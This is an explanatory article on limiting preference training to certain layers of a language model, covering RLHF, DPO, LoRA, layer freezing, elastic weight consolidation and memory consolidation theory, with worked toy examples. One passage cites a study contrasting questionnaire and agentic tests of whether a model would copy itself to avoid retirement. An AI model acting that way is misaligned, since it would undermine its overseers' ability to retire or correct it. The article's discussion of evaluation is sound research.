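# Can preference training limited to some layers change a model's values and keep its capabilities?

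## What would it mean to change a model's values but keep its capabilities?

Preference training is a late stage in making a large language model. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers use this training to make models helpful and honest and to keep them from assisting with harm. It can also lower a model's scores in areas such as reading comprehension or mathematics. One proposed remedy is to train only some of the model's layers, in the hope of changing its values while keeping its abilities.

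### Layers and the stream they share

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers (also called blocks) then revises these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each vector separately. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

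*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vectors as a "residual stream" shared by all layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the model predicts the next token from the final sum. So a change to layer 10 alters the input to layers 11 and up, even if their weights stay the same. The attention part of each layer is divided into heads, small units that run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Some researchers look for values in heads rather than in whole layers.

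### From pretraining to preferences

Developers train a model's weights in stages. The first is pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and gains most of its knowledge. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual next stages as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, and then reinforcement learning aimed at sound reasoning or human preferences.

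The classic version of the preference stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked the outputs of the resulting model. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to 50%, large positive differences toward 100% and large negative ones toward 0%.

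Reinforcement learning then raises the score of the answers that the language model generates. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers that π generates, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

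The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that the reward model can score reliably, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. But it applies only to outputs on the prompts used in the preference stage. It doesn't target specific layers, and it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't use.

### One pair of answers, with numbers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the model: r equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. What remains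 is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) ] )

Suppose a user asks whether a certain supplement cures diabetes. Answer a is a correct no with advice to see a doctor, and answer b is a confident yes. Let β be 0.1. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for the two whole answers. The margin is the change in a's log-probability since the start minus the change in b's.

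| | log-probability of a | log-probability of b | margin | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, run 1 | −37 | −43 | 8 | 0.371 |
| After training, run 2 | −45 | −51 | 8 | 0.371 |

Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whichever answer the model favoured. In run 1, the good answer has gained 3 in log-probability and the bad one has lost 5. Multiplying the difference of 8 by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the loss is now −ln 0.69, or 0.371. The pair also changes the model less, because DPO scales each pair's update by how wrongly the model still orders it, and that factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31.

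Run 2 has exactly the same loss, but the good answer has become about 150 times less probable. The bad answer has fallen even further, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. The loss doesn't measure whether those answers are better or worse.

### Freezing, slowing and adapters

Each training step moves a weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of its gradient times a learning rate. Freezing a layer means setting its learning rate to zero, and slowing it means giving it a smaller rate than the other layers. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, gave each layer a rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above it. They reasoned that layers need different amounts of change because they hold different kinds of information. The most general knowledge was thought to be in the bottom layers, an idea that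 came from image recognition. Their network had three layers, so the bottom one learned at about a seventh of the top one's rate. In a 32-layer transformer, the same factor would make the first layer's rate several trillion times smaller than the last layer's, effectively freezing it.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is another way to limit change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it, whose matrices are 16 wide on their thin side, has 131,072. LoRA does not by itself protect a layer, because the layer's output changes as soon as BA is no longer zero, and many developers put adapters in every layer. Freezing a layer under LoRA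 requires leaving the adapter out of it.

All of these methods can make the model change less overall, which makes it hard to tell whether the choice of layers matters. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), models with 6 million parameters learned English and then Spanish, reaching the same Spanish score in each run. They forgot less English at lower learning rates but needed proportionally more steps. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), full fine-tuning of GPT-2 at a suitably low learning rate beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. If a model forgets less when half of it is frozen, the reason may therefore be that it changed less overall, as it would at a lower learning rate, rather than which half was frozen.

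The usual safeguard is a matched-capacity control. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) compared rank-16 adapters in the middle third of Qwen2.5-7B's layers with rank-5 or rank-6 adapters in all of its layers. Both versions had 3.244 million trainable parameters, to isolate the effect of where the parameters are. This control is weaker than it may look, because it doesn't equalise how far the weights move during training.

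### Three outcomes that studies confuse

When researchers report that preference training limited to some layers worked, they may mean that people prefer the new answers, that the model kept its old abilities, or that its dispositions changed.

The standard measure of preferred answers is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the model's answer over a baseline's. Human judges are the gold standard, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), but they are costly, and the choice of workers can bias the result, so many studies use another language model as judge. A cheaper measure is held-out preference loss, the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. Part of the reason, as in run 2 above, is that the pairs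 are fixed texts, so a model can order them better while shifting probability toward bad answers that no pair contains. For example, on Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues' middle-layer adapter had a lower held-out loss than the matched adapter across all layers, yet both language models that compared answers in pairs favoured the all-layer version.

To measure retained abilities, researchers run benchmarks before and after training. The measured loss depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in reasoning score relative to the same model just before safety training. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so their figures also include the effects of SFT. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but during the same training, scores fell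 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax", and their results don't establish how large it is in other models.

A lower test score may also overstate how much capability a model has lost. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes absent abilities from latent ones, which a suitable prompt or a small change to the model's internal activity can still bring out. A model that has started giving short, cautious replies can do worse on a mathematics test without having lost any mathematical ability.

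Intact benchmark scores are weak evidence of success if the preference training had almost no effect. When Chen and colleagues confined the adapter to the nine lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the held-out loss ended at 0.6919, compared with 0.693 for a model with no preference training. A model that learned so little from the training would probably keep its abilities anyway.

Dispositions are the hardest to measure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon and still decline to. A value, in this sense, is a tendency that guides action across situations, so it has to be tested in situations unlike the training examples.

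In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four base models separately on each of 49 values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They then tested 66 values in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closes. If a model acted on a value in 40% of conflicts before training and 55% after, the score is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. Training on one value also changed others, which a win rate on the trained value alone would not have shown. Similarity between the values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with this spillover, while the best measures based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45.

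Even a test on new scenarios has limits when the scenarios are short descriptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast asking a model whether it would copy itself to avoid retirement with giving an agent real tools and having it piece together the same situation from a clutter of emails and chat messages. They think the model's answers are poor evidence of how the agent would act, though they concede that the empirical case is still preliminary. Researchers also need to train the model further and test it again, because a disposition that disappears after a little unrelated fine-tuning may only have covered an older one. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values more broadly.

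### The hopeful argument

The argument for training only some layers is that a model's abilities are in some layers and its values are in others, so training only the layers that hold the values would leave the abilities unchanged.

Three papers give some reason to try limiting preference training to certain layers. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of every attention head in six models to see which heads distinguish, say, honest from false answers. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads did so with more than 80% accuracy for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence, and across the models the heads for the first three were mostly in the middle layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied middle-layer activity from a preference-trained Llama model into its base model, and the base model's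 behaviour became more aligned, though the study covered only one model family and part of one dataset. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that small adapters trained on examples of refusal made reasoning models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to the original. The middle layers again worked best, but the training was SFT on refusals, which is narrower than changing a model's values.

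The argument needs more than these results supply. It rests on at least six premises:

1. Values and abilities occupy different parts of the network. Ma and colleagues found that suppressing the heads for one value also weakened others, because the heads overlap, and their check for side effects covered only the prediction of ordinary text. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) goes further and argues that no subset of parameters holds a target ability without a link to general features. On its account freezing can still help, because it stops unwanted drift elsewhere.
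2. The place where researchers can detect a value is also the right place to train it. Hase and colleagues found in 2023, as *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that editing the weights where a behaviour seems to sit is not always the best way to change it.
3. Frozen layers go on doing their old job, although the trained layers below them now send them different input.
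4. The layers left free have enough room to learn the preferences, by win rate as well as by loss.
5. The benefit comes from which layers train, and would not appear equally with a lower learning rate or a smaller adapter spread over the whole model.
6. What the trained layers acquire is a disposition, which carries over to new situations and survives later training.

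## What does research on memory consolidation say about protecting old learning?

Training only some layers is one answer to a problem much older than language models, which neuroscientists and machine learning researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that stores new and old learning in the same connections can learn quickly if those connections change easily, but it then overwrites what it knew. Making the connections harder to change protects the old knowledge but makes it harder to add to.

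*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) illustrates forgetting with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network first learns to tell zeros from ones almost perfectly. It then trains on twos and threes alone, and its accuracy on zeros and ones drops close to chance. This happens because of the order of training, since each update lowers the error on the current data only. The network has enough capacity for all ten digits and learns them without trouble when the training data are shuffled together.

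The Hopfield network, an older kind of memory network, does run out of capacity. With n neurons it can store about 0.138n random patterns, and beyond that limit it can't recall any of them. The remedy is to let old memories fade. If language models instead forget the way the digit network does, then some setting of their weights probably supports both the old abilities and the new preferences, and the difficulty is getting training to reach it.

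### Two systems that learn at different speeds

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals avoid the dilemma by having two learning systems. They started with evidence from amnesia. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, have great difficulty learning new facts and lose recent memories but keep remote ones. In some severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Rats and monkeys show the same pattern, but their memory loss covers a shorter period. In three experiments, animals remembered better when the damage came longer after learning, so the memories must have changed in form or place in the meantime.

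On this theory, the hippocampus records a new experience after one or a few exposures. It later reactivates the record, partly during sleep. Each reactivation reinstates the experience in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and slightly changes the connections there. Because reactivations of many different memories are interleaved, these changes add up where the experiences agree and cancel where they don't, so the neocortex gradually learns the structure the experiences share.

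McClelland and colleagues used a small simulated network to show why the neocortex has to learn slowly. The network already knew facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly. The researchers then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them fast but also began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, learning took longer but did very little damage to what the network already knew. Preference training on new data alone resembles presenting only the penguin facts.

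Giving new facts their own units, with little overlap with the old ones, could also reduce the damage. But McClelland and colleagues cite Robert French's 1991 objection that a network generalises because its representations of different things overlap, so removing the overlap also removes much of the generalisation. The same objection applies to changing a model's values. To guide behaviour in new situations, a value has to connect with what the model already knows about those situations, and a value added in complete isolation might not.

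Later work has made the division between the two systems less clear. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* reviews experiments in which rats that had learned where to find different flavours in an arena could rapidly consolidate new pairs of flavour and place if these fit the old set. Slow learning may therefore be needed mainly for material that conflicts with existing knowledge. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews evidence that the hippocampus itself contains a fast pathway that keeps episodes separate and a slower one that learns regularities within minutes or hours.

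In all of these versions, the slow system, the neocortex, keeps changing, and replay of old material protects what it has already learned. A developer who freezes most of a language model and trains the rest on preferences copies the separation of fast and slow parts but leaves out the replay.

### Synapses with several timescales

A second line of theory puts fast and slow learning inside each synapse, the connection between two neurons. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, began with the simplest case, a synapse that is either weak or strong. Storing a memory switches some of N synapses, each with probability q. Later events, arriving at a rate r, switch them again, so the trace of the memory shrinks in proportion to exp(−qrt), where t is the time since storage. The other memories in the same synapses create noise, and the memory is lost when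 its trace sinks to the level of that noise, after a time of roughly

ln(q√N) / (qr)

The logarithm makes the memory lifetime very short. With one event per synapse every five seconds and q = 1, a million synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion hold it for about a minute. Lowering q lengthens the lifetime but weakens the memory from the start. At the value of q that gives the longest lifetime, a new memory is less than three times as strong as the noise, however many synapses there are.

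They solved this by letting each synapse vary in how easily it changes as well as in strength. Strong and weak synapses can each be in any of several states. In the first state, an event that pushes toward the opposite strength always switches the synapse. In the second it does so half the time, in the third a quarter of the time, and so on. An event that pushes an already strong synapse to strengthen can't make it stronger, but may move it to the next state, where it is harder to weaken. When a synapse switches strength, it enters the first state for its new strength.

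At any moment, some synapses are easy to change and record new events, while others are hard to change and preserve old ones. With this mix, the memory trace fades as a power of time (t to the power −3/4), much more slowly than an exponential. Fusi and colleagues estimate that a million synapses would hold a memory for about 14 hours, but that estimate leaves out numerical constants. The formula they fitted to their simulations gives one to two hours, which is still more than a hundred times longer than synapses that act as simple switches would hold it.

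*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) improved on this with a model that Benna and Fusi compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and storing a memory means adding or removing liquid there. The change then spreads down the row. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is narrower, so levels further along change more slowly. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers pull the first one toward its long-run level. The memory trace fades as 1/√t, and a memory's lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

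Both models assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that the strengthening and weakening of connections are balanced. Training a deep network violates both assumptions, and Zenke and Laborieux suggest this may be one reason cascade models have had limited success in deep networks. Machine learning mostly took from these theories the general idea that each connection should carry some record of its importance.

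### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known machine version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It was partly inspired by experiments on mice. Learning a skill enlarges some of the small spines on neurons where synapses sit, the enlarged spines persist for months, and erasing them removes the skill. EWC gives a network something similar by adding a penalty to the loss for the new task:

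L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, and the sum runs over all weights. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Computing it involves running the trained network on inputs from the old task, sampling answers from the network's output probabilities, and measuring how steeply each answer's log-probability changes as the weight changes. Fᵢ is the average squared slope, so it is near zero if a small change in the weight hardly affects the answers' probabilities. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ also equals the curvature of that loss, so ½Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates how much the old loss rises when only that weight changes.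 The approximation ignores interactions between weights, so it can miss damage that occurs only when two weights change together.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights. Training on an old task left them at (1, 1), with Fisher values F = (10, 0.1), so the old task depends far more on the first weight than on the second. The loss on the new task is half the squared distance from (0, 0), so it starts at 1. Without protection, training would bring both weights to zero. Let λ be 1. The table shows where training ends under different kinds of protection. The equal penalty gives both weights a stiffness of 5.05, the average of the two Fisher values.

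| Protection | Final weights | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Freeze the first weight | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Freeze the second weight | (0, 1) | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal penalty on both | (0.83, 0.83) | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| EWC | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The two frozen versions serve as a small matched-capacity control. Each has one trainable weight, moves it the same distance, and reaches the same loss on the new task, yet one forgets a hundred times as much as the other. Freezing amounts to an infinite penalty on the chosen weights and no penalty on the others, so it works only if someone has chosen the right weights. EWC lets the important weight move slightly, which lowers the loss on the new task but causes a little more forgetting.

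Slowing a weight is different from applying EWC, although people often describe EWC as slowing down important weights. If the first weight learns at a tenth of the second one's rate, training passes through about (0.79, 0.10), where the old loss is up by 0.25. But nothing holds the weights there. If training continues long enough, they end at (0, 0), and the model forgets as much as in the unprotected run. A smaller learning rate protects old learning only when combined with a limit on training length or another force such as the KL penalty.

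### What the original experiments found

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, making new tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed random order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second, as in the table. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks while errors grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a study also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and added rotated digits. They too found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

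In a harder second test, an agent learned ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times. It could earn up to one point per game, with a full point for playing at human level. Without EWC, its total stayed below one point. With EWC, it learned to play several games but didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each. The agent also used other mechanisms, including a small set of parameters specific to each game and a module that identified which game it was playing.

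To find out what was limiting EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that favoured weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did about as much harm as the noise that favoured low-Fisher weights. The Fisher values therefore understated the importance of some weights. Anyone who chooses layers to train because they look unimportant could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

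Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure each weight's importance during training instead of after it. At every step, they multiply the weight's change by its gradient to get its share of the fall in the loss. They add up these shares over the whole task and divide the total by the square of the distance the weight has moved (plus a small constant, to avoid dividing by zero). If both weights in the example above had started the old task at 0, the first would have lowered the old loss by 5 and the second by 0.05, each while moving a distance of 1, so their importances would be 5 and 0.05. The penalty has no factor of ½, so with a strength of 1 it is identical to the EWC penalty in this example. In real networks, the curvature changes during training, so the two measures differ.

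In practice they performed about equally well on shuffled digits. On five tasks of two digits each, ordinary training fell to chance on the first two tasks by the end, while synaptic intelligence lost only a little accuracy. Zenke and colleagues also trained an image network on ten kinds of object and then on five further groups of ten. The protected network did better than the unprotected one on every group except the last. In a smaller experiment with two groups, protection raised accuracy on the second by about 4.5 percentage points, which suggests that preserving old features can help a network learn related tasks.

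### How far the analogy goes

Zenke and colleagues describe freezing as the simplest of the earlier remedies, and a lower learning rate for shared layers as a slightly less strict version. In that sense, training only some layers belongs to the same family of methods as EWC. But the theories of consolidation give little reason to select weights by layer. In these theories, protection depends on a connection's importance or timescale, and important and unimportant connections can be neighbours. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) found that only about one weight in a thousand reached the cap set on importance in an image network trained with EWC. Freezing a whole layer to protect a few such weights would also freeze many that could have learned something new.

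Depth could still be a useful guide if important weights were concentrated at certain depths. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that when two digit-recognition tasks differed greatly in how the pixels were shuffled, the network used mostly different weights for them in its early layers and shared weights near the output. They attribute this to the tasks having different inputs but the same ten labels. Preference training is closer to the reverse case, since the prompts are ordinary text and the desired answers change. Its changes might therefore belong in later layers, but an experiment on small networks trained on digits can't establish that for a transformer.

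Protecting only the place where a memory seems to be stored may not be enough. Zenke and Laborieux recount a 2015 simulation in which groups of neurons learned to respond to particular stimuli. Consolidation mattered most for the connections that carried the stimuli to these groups. Without it, those connections slowly weakened and the groups were cut off from their input, although the connections within them remained strong. A frozen layer is in a similar position when its input comes from layers that are still being trained.

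The biggest difference from the experiments above is that preference training is supposed to change how a model responds to prompts it could already answer. In those experiments, the old and new tasks were compatible, and the digit and object tests of synaptic intelligence gave most tasks their own output units. If someone computes Fisher values on the model's old outputs, EWC will protect weights that support an unwanted disposition along with those that support arithmetic. To avoid this, the old data would have to exercise the abilities worth keeping without exercising the dispositions that training is meant to change. It isn't clear that such data exist, because the same text reflects both a model's ability to answer a question and its choice of how to answer. Researchers have since tested EWC on aligned language models, and some methods protect directions in the weights instead of individual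 weights, but with either approach someone still has to determine which old learning is worth keeping.

### When a network stops learning

Protection can also go too far, and a network can lose its ability to learn even without any protection. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Although the tasks didn't get harder, the networks went from up to 88% accuracy on early tasks to doing about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. This failure differs from forgetting because it affects new tasks.

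The effect can occur with far fewer than thousands of tasks. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers also use in RLHF. Even with conditions held constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had grown steadily. This is a reason to check for the problem in long preference training runs, though a small robot controller trained from scratch is very different from a pretrained language model. Dohare and colleagues note that a systematic study of large language models would have been too expensive.

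Continual backpropagation, the proposed remedy, resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. This kept the networks learning, as did a mild penalty on large weights in many cases. EWC does nearly the opposite by protecting the weights that matter most, and neither method selects weights or units by layer depth.

Preserving a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning, doesn't by itself protect what it has already learned. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output, reduced the loss of plasticity in game-playing agents but didn't stop new learning from interfering with old. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes part of the loss of plasticity to nonlinearity. Deep networks without any nonlinear step keep their plasticity,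 but they can represent only linear relationships.

Freezing layers could help or hurt a model's plasticity. Frozen weights can't grow or drift, so they are unchanged if a developer unfreezes them later. While they stay frozen, however, all new learning has to happen in the remaining layers, so any plasticity lost over repeated rounds of preference training is lost in those layers.

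## What does freezing or slowing a layer do to the rest of the network?

Freezing a layer fixes the function it applies to its input, but the layer's output can still change if training changes the earlier layers that supply that input.

### A toy network

A network with three weights, w₁, a and b, is enough to show this. It turns an input x into h = w₁x and then produces an ability output, a·h, and a value output, b·h. All weights start at 1, and x is 1. Suppose developers want to raise the value output to 1.5 and keep the ability output at 1. The loss depends only on the value output, so a never changes. The table shows where training with small steps ends.

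| What trains | w₁ | b | Ability output | Value output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ only | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b only | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| w₁ and b at the same rate | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| w₁ at a tenth of b's rate | 1.05 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

Training only w₁ raises the ability output by half, even though the later weights a and b stay frozen. Lowering a to two thirds would correct this, but nothing in the loss favors lowering a. Freezing b therefore does more damage than freezing nothing, because the whole change has to happen in w₁, which both outputs share. Training only b leaves the ability output unchanged.

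Slowing w₁ works nearly as well as freezing it, and the protection lasts however long training runs. This is because every pair with w₁ × b = 1.5 minimises the new loss, and training stops at the first such pair it reaches. In the two-weight example in the section on consolidation, the slowed weight eventually moved all the way because only one setting of the weights minimised the new loss.

Training b changes only the value output because b feeds no other output, and a language model may have no such weight. Its answer to a sum and its decision to refuse a request are both expressed as next-token probabilities, which the same output matrix computes from the same final vector. The equivalent in the toy network is to multiply both outputs by a shared last weight c. Raising c to 1.5 then changes the ability output as much as the value output. A real model has far more weights, so some change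 to its last layers might change refusals without affecting arithmetic, but freezing the other layers doesn't steer training toward that change.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary SFT changed the weights of late layers most, while the bottom layers barely changed, almost as if they were frozen, so freezing them might have little effect on how far the weights move. The study also suggests that late layers are more tightly coupled to their neighbours than middle layers are, which is another reason to doubt that training can change the late layers in isolation.

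Training a few layers may still change some behaviours with little effect on the rest of the network. *LinguaMap* (2026) trained models to answer in the language the user wanted, and the best results came from training only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B or the last two of Qwen-3-32B. A model can change the language of an answer without changing its content, but honesty often requires different content, so the result may not carry over to honesty training.

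### How changes reach frozen units

Whether a frozen layer's output stays the same depends on the layers below it. If a developer freezes everything from the token vectors up to layer 10, those layers compute exactly what they did before on any given text, because nothing below them has changed. The output of a frozen layer above a trained one can change, because the trained layer can alter its input.

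Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, froze a set of feed-forward units in Qwen3-1.7B, trained the rest of the model, and measured the change in the frozen units' inputs. Attention accounted for about 49% of that change and the trainable feed-forward units for 27%. Most of the remaining 24% came from other frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss of old abilities by 57% or 68%, depending on the number format used in training.

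In a small image network, Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones. The network first learned to recognise everyday objects, then to read the digits in house numbers. It kept 57% accuracy on the objects and reached about 81% on the digits when the 70% of units frozen were chosen by how much they contributed and the connections were cut. With the connections left in place, freezing units chosen this way preserved less accuracy on the objects than freezing random ones. Developers can't easily make the same cut in a transformer, because the residual stream links every layer to all later ones.

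### Gradual unfreezing and per-layer learning rates

Early experiments on freezing and slowing layers mostly tested whether these methods help a network learn a new task. Howard and Ruder combined their per-layer learning rates with gradual unfreezing. They trained the last layer for one epoch (one pass through the data), then unfroze the layer below and trained both, and continued down until they were training the whole network. The table gives error rates in percent on movie reviews, question types and news topics. The schedule in the last two rows raises the learning rate briefly and then lowers it slowly.

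| Method | Reviews | Questions | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all layers at one rate | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Train only the last layer | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| All layers, per-layer rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing, schedule | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| Gradual unfreezing, schedule, per-layer rates | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Gradual unfreezing alone helped on only one of the three tasks. Per-layer rates helped on all three, but those runs also used a top learning rate ten times the uniform one, so two things changed at once. The learning-rate schedule seems to have mattered too, though no run in the comparison used it without unfreezing. Error on the new task stayed low late in training, when error under ordinary training had begun to rise, and Howard and Ruder inferred from this that their method prevented forgetting. But they didn't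 test the network on its old task of predicting text.

Gradual unfreezing has had mixed results on transformers. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), it slightly lowered performance on every task but sped up training. *Exploring Efficient Learning of Small BERT Networks with LoRA and DoRA* (2025) found that models trained better with gradual unfreezing than with all layers unfrozen at once, as long as the layers unfroze fairly quickly. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) used the method to adapt a text model to speech, unfreezing 32 layers from the top down at intervals of 5,000 steps, so the lowest stayed frozen for 155,000 steps.

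### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) how training all layers can harm a network's performance on inputs unlike its training data. They studied networks with good pretrained features (the internal signals a network computes from its input) and a new, untrained final layer.

In a small example, a network receives two kinds of input. Each kind has its own feature weight, which starts at 1, and the output is that weight times a shared final weight v, which starts at 0. The correct output for both kinds is 2, but the training data contain only the first kind. If only v trains, it rises to 2, and the network gets both kinds right. If everything trains, v reaches 1.25 and the first feature weight reaches 1.60, which multiply to 2. The second feature weight stays at 1 because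 no training example used it, so the network outputs 1.25 for the second kind. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion". In their simplified linear setting, they proved that it happens even with an infinitesimally small learning rate and that stopping early doesn't avoid it.

Their remedy is to train the final layer first and then the whole network. By that point the final layer already fits the features, so they need to change much less. They tested this on image networks, with average accuracy as follows:

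| What trains | Images like the training data | Images unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In a test on animal pictures, the two-step method moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. A poor learning rate probably doesn't explain the differences, since Kumar and colleagues tried several for each method that trained the whole network. But training only the final layer lost its advantage when the new images closely resembled the old ones.

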